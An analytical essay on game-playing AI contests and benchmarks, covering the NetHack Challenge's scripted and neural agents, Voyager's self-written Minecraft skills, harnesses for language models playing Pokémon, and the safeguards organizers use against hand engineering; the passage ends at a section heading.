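NetHack is a text-based game from 1987. The player must find the Amulet of Yendor in a dungeon of more than 50 levels and bring it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The contest also varied the character from game to game, so an agent might start as a strong Valkyrie or a weak Tourist.

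AIcrowd's *NetHack Competition Official Rules* did not restrict how teams built or trained their agents, so scripted agents were allowed. During the test, an agent had to act through the standard interface and could not contact anyone outside, but it could include a copy of the NetHack wiki. The organizers inspected finalists' code for improper interactions with the game.

Every entry competed in the overall ranking and in either a neural ranking, for agents that made substantial use of a neural network, or a symbolic one, for agents that didn't. A fourth ranking covered academic and independent teams. The organizers sorted entries into neural and symbolic using descriptions that the teams wrote, and decided doubtful cases themselves. The rules counted hybrids of networks and hand-written code as neural. Each ranking had the same prizes, $3,000 and $2,000, so a team with a good learning agent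 did not have to beat the scripts to win money.

The organizers ranked agents by games won, then by median score, then by mean score. Each final submission played 4,096 games, about 40 times as many as in the MineRL diamond contests, so luck affected the ranking much less.

### AutoAscend: thousands of small decisions, written down

The winner, AutoAscend, used no neural network. It reads the screen and keeps a record of the game, including every level it has visited, the items lying there, which monsters are peaceful, and what is in the character's bag. NetHack shows only one level at a time, so an agent without such a record soon loses track of useful things.

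The program acts through strategies. According to the team's code release, *AutoAscend*, each strategy has a condition for starting and a behaviour to carry out. One strategy can interrupt another. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat when the character is close to death.

In combat, the agent can move, hit, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions. It can also wait, or write the word "Elbereth" on the floor, which scares off weaker monsters. That makes $4 \times 8 + 2 = 34$ actions, and the program picks

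$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; s(a, x)$$

where $x$ is its record of the game and $s$ is a hand-written formula that gives each action a score. The team took its damage calculations from NetHack's source code and the wiki. It also wrote exceptions, such as never hitting a "floating eye" at close range.

The eating rules are simpler. The agent eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If it is hungry and there are no such corpses, it eats the rations it has collected. If it is fainting from hunger, it prays, unless it has already prayed in the last 500 turns. The team found that these rules helped a lot, especially with characters who are bad at fighting.

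AutoAscend also solves NetHack's boulder puzzles, identifies unknown items by their shop prices, and follows the guard out if it falls into a vault. Each routine is modest, but a learner would have to discover it from a score that rarely reflects it.

### RAPH: a neural winner with a hand-written controller

RAPH won the neural ranking. At each step, its program measures the distance to the nearest monster. If a monster is within view, a neural network chooses the action. Otherwise, the program goes down a list of hard-coded skills for eating, exploring and managing items, and runs the first one that applies. People set the order of the list and the trigger for each skill.

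The team trained the network by reinforcement learning on fights alone, joining together the stretches of play in which a hostile monster was in view. The network has 19 actions: eight for moving or hitting, eight for shooting, and three hard-coded ones for waiting, praying and writing "Elbereth". Its inputs are features that the team designed by hand.

| | AutoAscend | RAPH | KakaoBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
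| Place | First overall | First in neural ranking | Second in neural ranking |
| What to do next | Written | Written | Learned |
| Fighting | Written | Learned | Learned |
| Eating, exploring, items | Written | Written | Learned |
| Other knowledge put in by hand | Source code and wiki | Features, composite actions | Structured actions, shaped rewards |

RAPH broke no rule, since the neural ranking allowed hybrids. But its first place is poor evidence of how well a neural network can play NetHack, because the label "neural" means only that an agent relies substantially on a network. KAIROS's heavily scripted 2021 agent would also have qualified.

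The network may still be responsible for much of the score, since RAPH's team says that most points in NetHack come from fighting. But the scripts kept the character fed and led it to monsters, and nobody reported how the agent would have scored with a hand-written fighter. AutoAscend's team suggested replacing its combat formula with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on its 34 actions. Swapping the two teams' fighters would have been a very informative experiment.

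KakaoBrain's agent is closer to what most people would expect of a neural entry, since its networks chose every action. The team trained six networks for 10 billion steps each, one for each of five difficult roles and one for all the other roles. But it also redesigned the actions by hand and shaped the rewards for particular roles. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) describes the third-placed neural entry, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, as the best fully data-driven one. By that judgement, the top two neural entries don't show how far learning alone could get.

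### The scripts win, and nobody wins the game

The top three agents overall were symbolic, and the next three were neural. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, nearly three times RAPH's. Piterbarg and colleagues put the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than fourfold, presumably because they leave out RAPH, which is a hybrid. The neural entries still scored almost five times as high as the learning agent published with the environment in 2020.

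No agent came close to winning. The organizers' results post on the NetHack Challenge website reports no wins in more than half a million evaluation games. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 is just above a beginner's, while winning human games average 6.98 million points. AutoAscend did much better with strong characters, and about one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000.

Hambro and colleagues give three main reasons for the scripts' success. A programmer can write a plan such as "find Minetown" directly, while learning to break a long task into plans is an unsolved problem in reinforcement learning. A programmer can also copy facts from the wiki, such as the strength of each piece of armour, but it is unclear how to give such facts to a learning agent. And a script can easily store information for thousands of steps until it becomes useful. These explanations are plausible,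 but the contest didn't test them separately.

Both prize-winning symbolic teams told the organizers that they had meant to enter the neural ranking but found that their scripts scaled much better. These teams often had extensive experience with machine learning, so scripts were not their only option. The organizers had also supplied a working neural agent to build on but nothing similar for symbolic teams, which made scripting relatively harder.

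The NetHack result is cleaner evidence than MineRL's two tracks provided that year, because every NetHack entrant had the same observations and faced the same test. It suggests that a capable team with about five months would score higher by writing rules than by training an agent. It can't show how good a learning agent could have become, because teams spent different amounts of effort and computing power.

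### How to raise a median

A median score rewards an agent for getting a decent result in most games and gives no credit for turning a good game into a spectacular one. Suppose a cautious agent scores between 5,000 and 8,000 in 60% of games and less in the rest. A bold agent reaches 5,000 in only 40% of games, but scores 100,000 in 10% of all games. The bold agent has the higher mean, at least 10,000 compared with at most 8,000, but the cautious agent has the higher median because it reaches 5,000 in more than half of its games.

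Many entrants evidently understood this, and their agents stayed on the upper levels, killing weak monsters for points. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes AutoAscend as staying on the first dungeon level until its character reached experience level 8, then descending quickly. RAPH seems to have stayed on the first dungeon level almost entirely. Some agents also quit a game once they had enough points, to save time for the remaining games. RAPH quit 46% of its games, and AutoAscend quit 34%.

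Camping protects a weak character, but it can't lead to the Amulet. Hambro and colleagues also think camping explains why so many characters starved, since the upper levels run out of food. AutoAscend's character fainted from hunger in 93% of games, partly because its third eating rule has it pray only after it starts fainting.

These tactics weaken even the agent claim, which is that an entry does the task. The score shows that AutoAscend was good at collecting points with an average character, but not that it was making progress towards winning. Learning agents exploited the metric as readily as scripts did, so a ban on hand engineering would not have fixed the problem. The organizers concluded that a future contest should use a different measure, perhaps one based on milestones.

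### Training networks on the script's games

Piterbarg and colleagues used AutoAscend to generate demonstrations. They modified its code to record each keystroke and which of its eleven main strategies produced it. They then ran it for about 110,000 games and recorded 3.2 billion steps.

Ordinary behavioural cloning would train a network to predict the keystroke. The version with strategy labels has two levels:

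$$g_t \sim h(g \mid o_{\le t}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{g_t}(a \mid o_{\le t})$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is what the agent has seen so far. The upper level $h$ predicts which strategy $g_t$ AutoAscend would be using, and a separate policy for that strategy then picks the keystroke $a_t$. This allows a direct test of whether learners do badly because they lack a hierarchy of plans.

The researchers tried this with two kinds of network. The first is an LSTM, which carries a running summary of the game from step to step. The second adds a transformer, which processes the last 64 steps in detail. They trained each network with cloning alone (offline) and with cloning plus practice in the game (online), for 48 hours on one GPU each time. These are the median scores.

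| Network | Offline, keystrokes only | Offline, with strategies | Online, keystrokes only | Online, with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 403 | 614 | 779 | 972 |
| LSTM plus transformer | 914 | 731 | 887 | 894 |

AutoAscend itself scored 4,918 in the same comparison.

Piterbarg and colleagues report improvements over earlier fully neural agents of 127% offline and 25% online. The offline gain, from 403 to 914, comes from the transformer, which was trained without strategy labels and did worse with them. Only the online gain, from 779 to 972, comes from the labels. The labels also helped the LSTM offline, and extra parameters can't explain that benefit, because a larger network without labels did not improve.

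The best network still scored only a fifth as much as the script it imitated, and probably less than RAPH. Piterbarg and colleagues deliberately left out anything specific to NetHack and accept that this lowered their scores. More data seemed unlikely to close the gap, because the mean score levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of games approached 100,000. Doubling the size of the transformer network lowered its score. But the training runs were small, at two days on one GPU, and much larger ones might do better.

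Long games make AutoAscend difficult to copy. Its median game lasts about 27,500 steps, so a network that copied it correctly 99.9% of the time would still make about 27 mistakes, any of which could be fatal. The network also has no access to AutoAscend's internal records, such as what it left on another level, and has to infer their contents.

### Does a copied script count as learned?

The network's behaviour is learned. None of AutoAscend's rules run while it plays, and it would count as a neural agent under the contest's definitions even without the clause on hybrids. But its knowledge came from programmers. If the network eats a fresh corpse at the right moment, it does so because someone wrote an eating rule and the network trained on thousands of examples of the results.

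The comparisons between networks in the table are more useful for judging the method claim than the absolute scores. Every network trained on the same games for the same amount of time, so AutoAscend's skill can't explain why one did better than another. The experiment is good evidence that strategy labels help an LSTM imitate this demonstrator.

It is weaker evidence about learning from people. Recordings of human games don't include labels for the plan behind each keystroke, so somebody would have to add them or train a program to infer them. People also can't supply 110,000 games on request. Running the same training program on human NetHack games would be a good test, but the large public collection of them doesn't record which keys the players pressed.

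Copying also creates a loophole in contests that ban scripts. A team could write a script, record it playing, train a network on the recordings and submit only the network. Anyone who inspected the network would find no hand-written rules in it. In MineRL's diamond contests, the organizers guarded against this by retraining the final entries with the official human recordings.

### NetHack agents since then

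Scripts stayed ahead for some time. *Syllabus* (2024) still describes reinforcement learning by practice in the game as behind both hand-written agents and behavioural cloning. The NetHack Wiki lists BotHack, a script, as the first bot to win NetHack, in an earlier version of the game. Hambro and colleagues say that such bots often relied on bugs the developers have since removed, and that as of 2022 no bot they knew of had won the version used in the contest.

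Language models started out playing NetHack very badly. *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing them, takes the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level a model reaches and converts these into the share of human games that went on to win from that point. The best model in its late 2024 results on the *NetHack Learning Environment* averaged 1.57%. *BALROG* reports that GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called rotten food dangerous when asked.

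Models have since improved a great deal. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that the best published BALROG game, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6%. They gave GPT-5.6 a searchable log of everything that had happened to it, and its best first game reached 25.7%. When it kept the log across five consecutive games, its best game reached 40.8%. However, all five games used the same random seed, so what the agent learned about the dungeon in one game could help in the next, an advantage AutoAscend did not have.

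People who reach the tenth level have usually prepared for it, but an agent can get the same mark by running down the stairs and dying there, so these percentages are not chances of winning. The measure could therefore reward reckless diving, just as the median score rewarded camping.

Hand-written code still makes a large difference to how well language models play NetHack. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills for the game, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. They ran 14 models with and without these skills, the kind of ablation that the 2021 contest lacked.

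| Average over 14 models | Single keystrokes only | Hand-written skills only |
|---|---|---|
| BALROG progress | 0.69% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 318 |
| Deepest level reached | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The comparison probably understates the value of hand-written code, because the models without skills still had a program that tracked the map and inventory. The skills also made training more effective. With the same number of updates, two small models gained about seven times as many dungeon levels when trained with skills as with keystrokes. Part of that advantage comes from more experience, since a single call to a skill can cover many steps of the game.

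The best of these trained models averaged 1,016 points, while AutoAscend averaged 8,556 in Piterbarg and colleagues' tests. But the model reached dungeon level 5.9 on average, compared with 3.1 for AutoAscend. The test conditions differed, so neither comparison is exact, but the 2021 script may still score far more points while a small model with scripts gets deeper into the dungeon.

People no longer have to write the scripts themselves. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write complete programs for other games, including StarCraft II, where some of the programs beat the strongest built-in opponent without calling any model during play. The NetHack Challenge's rules would put such a program in the symbolic ranking, even though a neural network wrote it.

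## Language-model agents that write their own scripts, and the harnesses people write for them

In the Minecraft contests, people wrote the scripts, and training algorithms produced the networks, so a reviewer could at least ask which parts of an agent were scripted and which were learned. Language models now write scripts too. They act in a game through a harness, which is the code, tools and prompts that people place around a model. A harness can contain as much knowledge of the task as any state machine, and in long games a model's progress has often depended on it.

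### How Voyager writes a skill

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early agent of this kind. It plays Minecraft by having the language model GPT-4 write short JavaScript programs, called skills. It tests each program in the game and stores the ones that work, without changing GPT-4's weights.

Here is how a skill for making a stone shovel gets into the library.

1. One call to GPT-4 acts as the curriculum. It receives the agent's inventory, its surroundings and a list of finished and failed tasks, and proposes the next task, such as crafting a stone shovel.
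2. The program looks up the five stored skills that seem most relevant. A second call to GPT-4 receives these and a set of control functions, and writes a new function.
3. The function runs in the game. If the agent is short of wood, a message comes back that it can't make sticks because it needs two more planks.
4. GPT-4 receives this message and revises the code, adding a check for planks and a step that gathers wood if there are too few.
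5. A third call to GPT-4 compares the inventory with the task and decides whether the agent has succeeded. If not, it suggests a correction. After four failed attempts, the curriculum proposes something else.
6. Once the check succeeds, the smaller model GPT-3.5 writes a description of the function, and the program stores the code under a numerical encoding of that description.

Later skills can call `craftStoneShovel()` as a single step. In 96.5% of 309 test lookups, the right skill was among the five retrieved.

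### What people supplied

Voyager controls its character through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for Minecraft bots that includes pathfinding. Wang and colleagues wrote eight more functions on top of it. One of them, `craftItem`, finds a crafting table within 32 blocks, walks to it, looks up the recipe and makes the item. Many agents in the MineRL diamond contests failed at crafting, which Voyager can do with one line of code. Another function, `mineBlock`, searches for blocks by name within the same distance without checking whether the agent can see them. Later experiments by Yi and colleagues showed how much access to hidden blocks can help.

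GPT-4 received no images. The harness gave it the names of nearby blocks and creatures, the agent's position and health, and the type of landscape. At first the prompt listed only a few hand-picked items, including logs, planks, furnaces and pickaxes. The harness added the rest as the agent completed more tasks. In a MineRL entry, that would have counted as choosing features by hand.

The prompts also contained tips about the game. An example program explored downwards for iron, with a comment that iron is usually underground. The examples for the checking step explained that raw iron in the inventory means the agent has mined iron ore, and that rotten flesh means it has killed a zombie. If the agent died, it came back to life nearby with all its belongings.

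The curriculum prompt told GPT-4 to seek variety and avoid tasks that were too hard. It also ruled out building, placing, planting and trading, because the checking step couldn't confirm them from the agent's status. This excludes tasks like BASALT's waterfall, animal pen and house, which most need human feedback.

### What the ablations measured

Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of three other language-model agents that Wang and colleagues adapted to Minecraft. Voyager took 21 rounds on average to make iron tools, compared with 135 for AutoGPT. It was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three runs.

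Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the agent.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of GPT-4's curriculum | 93% fewer items |
| No checking step | 73% fewer items |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | About 82% fewer items |
| No skill library | Progress levels off late; iron tools take 29 rounds and no run reaches diamond tools |

The random curriculum was a weak baseline. It drew its tasks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so it could assign a diamond sword before the agent had any wood. Wang and colleagues also tested a curriculum written by a person, and report that it did worse than GPT-4's. But the human-written curriculum was a list of ten steps ending with one diamond, and they scored it on the number of different items the agent obtained. A list that stops at a diamond was bound to score poorly on that measure, so the result isn't evidence that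 GPT-4 plans better than a person who knows the game.

The library mainly made Voyager faster. In a new world, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a lava bucket and a compass in all three attempts at each. Without the library, it failed only one of twelve attempts, but it needed more rounds. AutoGPT completed none of the four tasks alone, but succeeded in four of twelve attempts with Voyager's library, so the scripts were useful to an agent that hadn't written them.

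None of these experiments removed the control functions, so they don't measure how far GPT-4 would have got if it had to press keys, as MineRL's agents did. Wang and colleagues decline to compare Voyager with such agents because of this difference in controls.

### Why the old distinction stops working

An entry in the 2019 diamond contest chose its action by $a = g(o, \pi_\theta(o))$, where people wrote the code $g$ and training produced the weights $\theta$ of the policy. In Voyager the weights stay fixed and the code changes:

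$$g_{k+1} = W_\theta(p, g_k, f_k)$$

Here $W_\theta$ is the language model, $p$ is the prompt, $g_k$ is the current program and $f_k$ is the feedback from running it. The agent then acts by running the finished program.

The output is a script by any ordinary definition. It has fixed steps and conditions on the inventory, and a MineRL reviewer would have rejected it. But no entrant wrote it, and it improved in response to feedback, which is what people usually mean by learning, although no weights changed.

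GPT-4 had learned a lot about Minecraft in training, from what people have written about the game. Wang and colleagues gave it a wiki to consult but found the wiki optional, since even GPT-3.5 had already learned how the game works. OpenAI's VPT, which was trained on online videos, raised a similar problem in BASALT 2022. In both cases the knowledge came from people who weren't thinking about the benchmark.

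The feedback $f_k$ can also come from a person. Voyager couldn't see what it built, so Wang and colleagues had people look at its structures and say what was wrong, or break a large project into smaller steps. Voyager learned from this human feedback to write scripts that built a house and a Nether portal, a rectangular stone gateway. The paper shows pictures of the progress but gives no success rates.

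### Tests that still work

Researchers can still ask who supplied the knowledge of the task and when, and whether an agent's behaviour changes when the feedback changes, even though asking whether the behaviour is scripted or learned is no longer useful.

| Part of the agent | Who supplied the knowledge | When | Does it change with feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS's script for pouring water | The entrants | Before the test | No |
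| Voyager's control functions | Its designers and Mineflayer's developers | Before the run | No |
| Tips in Voyager's prompts | Its designers | Before the run | No |
| Recipes GPT-4 remembers | People who wrote about Minecraft | Before anyone built Voyager | No, but an error message can correct them |
| Voyager's skills | GPT-4, using all of the above | During the run | Yes |
| The house built with human criticism | GPT-4 and the person watching | During the run | Yes |

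Filling in the last column requires an experiment. Removing feedback, as Wang and colleagues did, shows that the agent needs it. Testing whether the agent follows the feedback requires changing what people ask for. For example, one group of people could ask for a low wooden house and another for a tall stone one. KAIROS's 2021 agent, which replayed a recorded building sequence, would build the same house for both groups.

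A similar trick can separate what the agent remembers from what it learns during play. Suppose experimenters change the game so that a pickaxe needs five planks. An agent that relies on memory will keep trying the old recipe, while one that uses its error messages should adjust after a few failures.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of six video games for testing language models, checks whether models had memorized one of the games. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom mystery, models whose output resembled fans' online transcripts of the game tended to score higher. *lmgame-Bench* then masked the names, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning. The correlation disappeared, and the rankings instead matched the judged quality of the models' reasoning. Some of the earlier scores probably came from remembering the game's script.

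### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

In 2025, two public live streams showed language models playing Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player explores a large world and trains creatures to fight. Claude played Pokémon Red and Gemini played Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. Their harnesses were very different, but when Gemini finished first, many viewers took this as a comparison of the models. The table draws on the developer's account on the Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025) page and the description of Claude's harness in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026).

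| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Screenshot, location, walkable tiles, state of its team | Screenshot with a grid, data from the game's memory, a text map of explored areas |
| Finding a route | An automatic navigation tool | Another copy of Gemini, which reasons out a path |
| Memory | Summaries and a knowledge base in files | A summary about every 100 actions |
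| Extra help | None listed | A copy of Gemini for boulder puzzles, and another that criticizes play every 25 turns |

The developer, Joel Zhang, is an engineer with no connection to Google. When asked online why Gemini had done better, Zhang answered "Better framework, in my opinion", according to the post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* The Gemini page also includes a request that viewers not treat the stream as a benchmark.

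Some of this help was very specific. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) points out that the boulder tool exists for only one kind of puzzle. The tool was a prompt for another copy of Gemini, so the model still had to find the solution. But a person had noticed where Gemini got stuck and prepared a prompt for that situation, much as people usually do when they write a state machine.

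Zhang also changed the harness during the first run. The Gemini page describes these changes as general improvements and lists one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. According to the post, Zhang also told Gemini, when it was lost in a maze, to stay on that floor and solve it, but Gemini left the floor anyway. The page doesn't list this second instruction, which shows why a developer's summary is a poor substitute for a complete log of interventions.

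The first run took more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon*. Karten and colleagues report 406 hours for a complete game, evidently the second run, in which Zhang planned not to intervene. By then the harness had improved and Google had released a newer version of the model, so the shorter time can't be attributed to either change alone.

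PC Gamer quotes Google DeepMind's observation that Gemini sometimes stopped using the pathfinder altogether when its team was in poor health. Gemini also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the record of past play grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), so the regular summaries were important.

The model matters a great deal too. In a later race through Pokémon Crystal, also run by Zhang, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory* reports. If both had the same harness, this race is much better evidence about models than the one between Claude and Gemini.

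### The same model with and without a harness

lmgame-Bench tested ten models with and without a harness. For the puzzle games, the harness reads the positions of objects from the game's software and gives them to the model as a text table. It also keeps a record of recent moves and adds written reflections on past mistakes. Some of the scores are below, with the score without the harness first.

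| Model | Candy Crush | Sokoban | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 106 → 647 | 2 → 8 | 8 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 177 → 416 | 1 → 4.3 | 8 → 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126 → 484 | 0 → 2.3 | 3 → 7 |
| GPT-4o | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Random play | 117 | 0 | 0 |

The harness raised the share of game runs that beat random play from 60% to 86.7%. It also changed how the models ranked. In Candy Crush, OpenAI's o3 scored below random play when it had to read the screen, but far above every other model when it received the board as text. Most of the o3 scores come from a single run, but a change that large is unlikely to be luck.

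The designers also switched on the parts of the harness separately, which is the kind of ablation that KAIROS's agent needed. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model o4-mini scored 1.3 without the text board and 5.3 with it, whether or not it also had memory. So o4-mini could already plan some of these puzzles but had trouble perceiving the board.

The harness uses o3 to write the reflections for every model, and to describe the picture in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. This makes the comparison less clear, because a weaker model's score in those games depends partly on o3's abilities, and o3 may benefit from advice written in its own style.

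### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues organized a contest at NeurIPS 2025 to standardize such comparisons. In its speedrunning track, agents had to play Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones as quickly as possible. The game kept running while an agent chose its next action, whereas in the live streams it had paused between actions.

The PokéAgent Challenge allowed any method as long as "the final action comes from a neural network". The organizers wanted solutions that generalize, so the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* also ruled out "heavy heuristics", but it didn't define the term. Entrants had to submit logs, from which the organizers could tell whether an agent had played through the official interface, but not who had designed its behaviour.

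The organizers also asked teams to list their agent's information, tools, memory, feedback and special training, planning to use the lists to calculate an adjusted score. After comments from the community, they ranked entries on raw performance alone and kept the lists for separate judges' awards. They therefore did not have to decide how many minutes to adjust an entry's score for using a pathfinding tool.

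Of 22 teams with valid entries, six finished.

| Place and team | Time | What chose the actions | Task knowledge put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heatz | 40:13 | A network trained first on scripts and then by practice | Sub-goals and scripts written by a language model |
| 2. Hamburg PokéRunners | 1:14:43 | Several networks trained by reinforcement learning | Shaped rewards and a list of milestones and places |
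| 3. anthonys | 1:29:17 | A language model with a pathfinding program | Seven hand-written phases, preset button sequences, map data from the game's memory |
| 5. Deepest | 2:04:29 | A language model with tools | A guidebook and pictures of the buildings to look for |

An average human player took 1:22:05, and the best human speedrunner the organizers had took 18 minutes.

The third-placed agent was a state machine with fixed phases and a separate language-model prompt for each. Deepest's agent could use only the parts of the map it had seen, a stricter limit than most, but its guidebook specified where to meet a rival and which Pokémon to choose against the first gym leader. MineRL's 2020 rules would have banned both designs and Hamburg's shaped rewards. The PokéAgent rules allowed all three, and the judges gave Deepest an award for finishing in the fewest actions.

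Heatz's method is harder to classify. A language model divided the route into sub-goals, wrote a test and then a script for each, and revised the scripts that failed, using short logs of what had happened. Once the scripts worked, the team trained networks to imitate them and improved the networks by reinforcement learning. During practice, the agent at first followed the script for 10% of its actions, and this share gradually fell to zero.

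AutoAscend's imitators in NetHack suggested the same loophole, training a network on scripts. If a person had written all of Heatz's scripts, the final action would still have come from a neural network. The PokéAgent Challenge's *Official Competition Rules* required winners to hand over enough code to regenerate their agents, so the organizers could have found the scripts but could not have told from the code alone who wrote them.

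Unlike the networks that copied AutoAscend, Heatz's networks improved on the scripts they learned from. They found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles, and ran faster than the scripts, some of which had to wait for a vision model. Speed matters a lot because the game doesn't pause. The team doesn't report a finishing time for the scripts alone, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from reinforcement learning.

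Karten and colleagues also ran their own comparison of five models in one harness. Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always finished but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Without a harness, the models they tried made essentially no progress. General coding tools such as Claude Code also did badly, even with a pathfinding tool for the game, because they lost track of what they had already done.

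Newer models are faster. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Opus 5 reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

### Models that build their own harness

A model that can write a skill can also write the tools and notes it works with. Karten, Zhang and others tested this with Continual Harness. *Prime Agent* (2026), which uses the same design, explains that the model can save instructions, facts, programs and descriptions of helper agents, and revise them based on what happens during play, while its weights stay fixed.

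In Pokémon, a harness that the model built from scratch closed most of the gap between a minimal harness and one that experts engineered by hand, according to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The remaining gap roughly measures what the experts' work still adds. A weaker model, Flash-Lite, stalled below 20%, so the approach helps only models that are already fairly capable.

Models can also write the entire game-playing program, as Huang and Xiao's coding agents did for StarCraft II. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 short text games, using the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash. After an average of 89 rounds of revision, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The programs beat GPT-5.2 on three games, lost on five and tied on eight, so the two were about equal. But testing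 the GPT-5.2 models cost around $640, while the finished programs cost almost nothing to run. These games are far simpler than Minecraft or Pokémon, and Lou and colleagues leave richer games for later work.

One mode of SpeedrunBench brings this closer to long games. Agents start from Opus 5's recorded run and get 200 iterations to shorten the route to the first badge. A human scripter would polish one route through one game in the same way, and a model can now do that work overnight.

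Having several tasks was one of BASALT's main defences against scripting, but it weakens when scripts are quick to write. In the earlier invented example, scripting took less time than a general method for up to seven tasks. If a language model cuts the time per script from two weeks to 0.6, that limit rises to 119 tasks. Models also make general methods quicker to build, but even if building one takes three weeks instead of twelve, the limit is 29. Once writing a script takes no longer than adapting the general method to a new task, scripting will be faster however many known tasks there are.

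A system that can write a good script for any task it is given is itself a general method. Voyager's four tasks in a new world tested this on a small scale, although all four relied on the same recipes and control functions.

### What reading the code can still catch

Voyager's skills contain many conditions of the kind MineRL's reviewers searched for. Its program for smelting iron, for instance, crafts a furnace if there isn't one in the inventory. A reviewer who found that line in a contest entry couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written it. An entrant could write a script and credit it to a model, or coach a model through writing one weeks before the deadline.

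Reviewers would also have to search for more than if-statements, because Deepest's information about which Pokémon to choose was in a guidebook and its information about the destination buildings was in pictures.

A better check would be for the organizers to delete the stored skills and run the writing process again. This would remove scripts, which retraining in 2019 left in place. A model that wrote its scripts from feedback should be able to write working ones again from nothing. The prompts and control functions would remain, so somebody would still have to read them, but they are much shorter than a library of skills. Organizers would also need access to the same model, which is difficult if a company has changed or withdrawn it. Wang and colleagues had similar results with two versions of GPT-4, so an exact match may not always be necessary.

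Such a rerun can't remove what a model has already learned about the game. Banning that knowledge would amount to banning language models, so contest organizers who allow them have to change the game or accept that the models have an advantage.

### Should the harness count?

One view is that a harness is part of the system. Karten and colleagues write that their results reflect the model and harness together, which seems unavoidable because the models alone made no progress. Anyone who uses an agent for long tasks will use it with tools and a memory. Zhang defends Gemini's map in a similar way, arguing that human players build a map in their heads and that the harness made up for current models' inability to do this.

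The opposing view is that the harness supplies the abilities that a long game is meant to test. A model that receives a map, a route finder and a list of goals has to perceive, navigate and plan much less. A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* agreed that the comparison was more about one programmer's skill at building harnesses. A harness can also hide what a model can do unaided. Zhang says that Gemini sometimes solved the boulder puzzles without the special tool, but viewers of the later run couldn't have seen how often.

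Each view is right for a different kind of claim. The harness belongs in a test of whether an agent can finish Pokémon, and researchers should describe it. To show that one model is better than another, they should run both with the same harness, and preferably repeat the comparison with other harnesses, since o3's results in Candy Crush show how much a ranking can depend on the choice. Even a shared harness may favour the model its designers used while building it. *Self-Harness* (2026), which let three models revise their own harnesses for coding and app tasks, starts from the observation that different models need different harnesses.

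Neither kind of comparison tests learning from human feedback. The Pokémon contests score programmed milestones, and nobody varied what people told the agents while keeping the model and harness fixed. The house Voyager built comes closer to testing this than any of the speedruns, but it is only a demonstration.

Letting each model build its own harness removes part of the dispute, because the quality of the harness is then the model's own achievement. People still write the outer program that controls what the model may save and when it may revise what it saved. But that program, unlike a tool for pushing boulders, can be the same for every model and every game.

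## What the cases share, where they differ, and what this means for benchmark design

The contest organizers used eight safeguards. Some were meant to keep hand engineering out, and others to leave room for learning methods alongside it.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What gets past it | How organizers enforce it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written ban | Openly hand-written policies and rewards | Designs the wording doesn't cover, such as conditions applied to the training data | They answer questions and rule on doubtful cases | Many hours of rulings, and fewer newcomers |
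| Code review | Scripts that a reader can recognize | Knowledge built into the choice of stages, and entries submitted after the review | People read the leading entries | More time than the 2019 organizers expected |
| Retraining | Extra computing power, stored weights, one-off lucky runs | All hand-written code | They run the training code on their own machines | Up to 390 machine-days in 2019, and late results |
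| Obfuscation | Scripts that name an action or an item | Programs that find the right vectors in the demonstrations | The software does it | Learning becomes harder too |
| Altered environments | Memorized maps, routes and colours | Recipes and the order of the stages | The software loads new worlds and textures | New versions of the demonstrations |
| Tasks without a checker | Simple hand-written reward functions | Scripts that produce one acceptable result | People compare videos | Thousands of judgments, almost $15,000 in 2022 |
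| Separate tracks | Scripts crowding out restricted methods | Hybrids that meet a loose definition of "neural" | They sort entries or apply different rules | More prizes and evaluation |
| Research prizes | Nothing, but they reward work that the ranking misses | Everything | Advisers read descriptions and watch videos | $5,000 in 2022 |

### Limits that a computer can count

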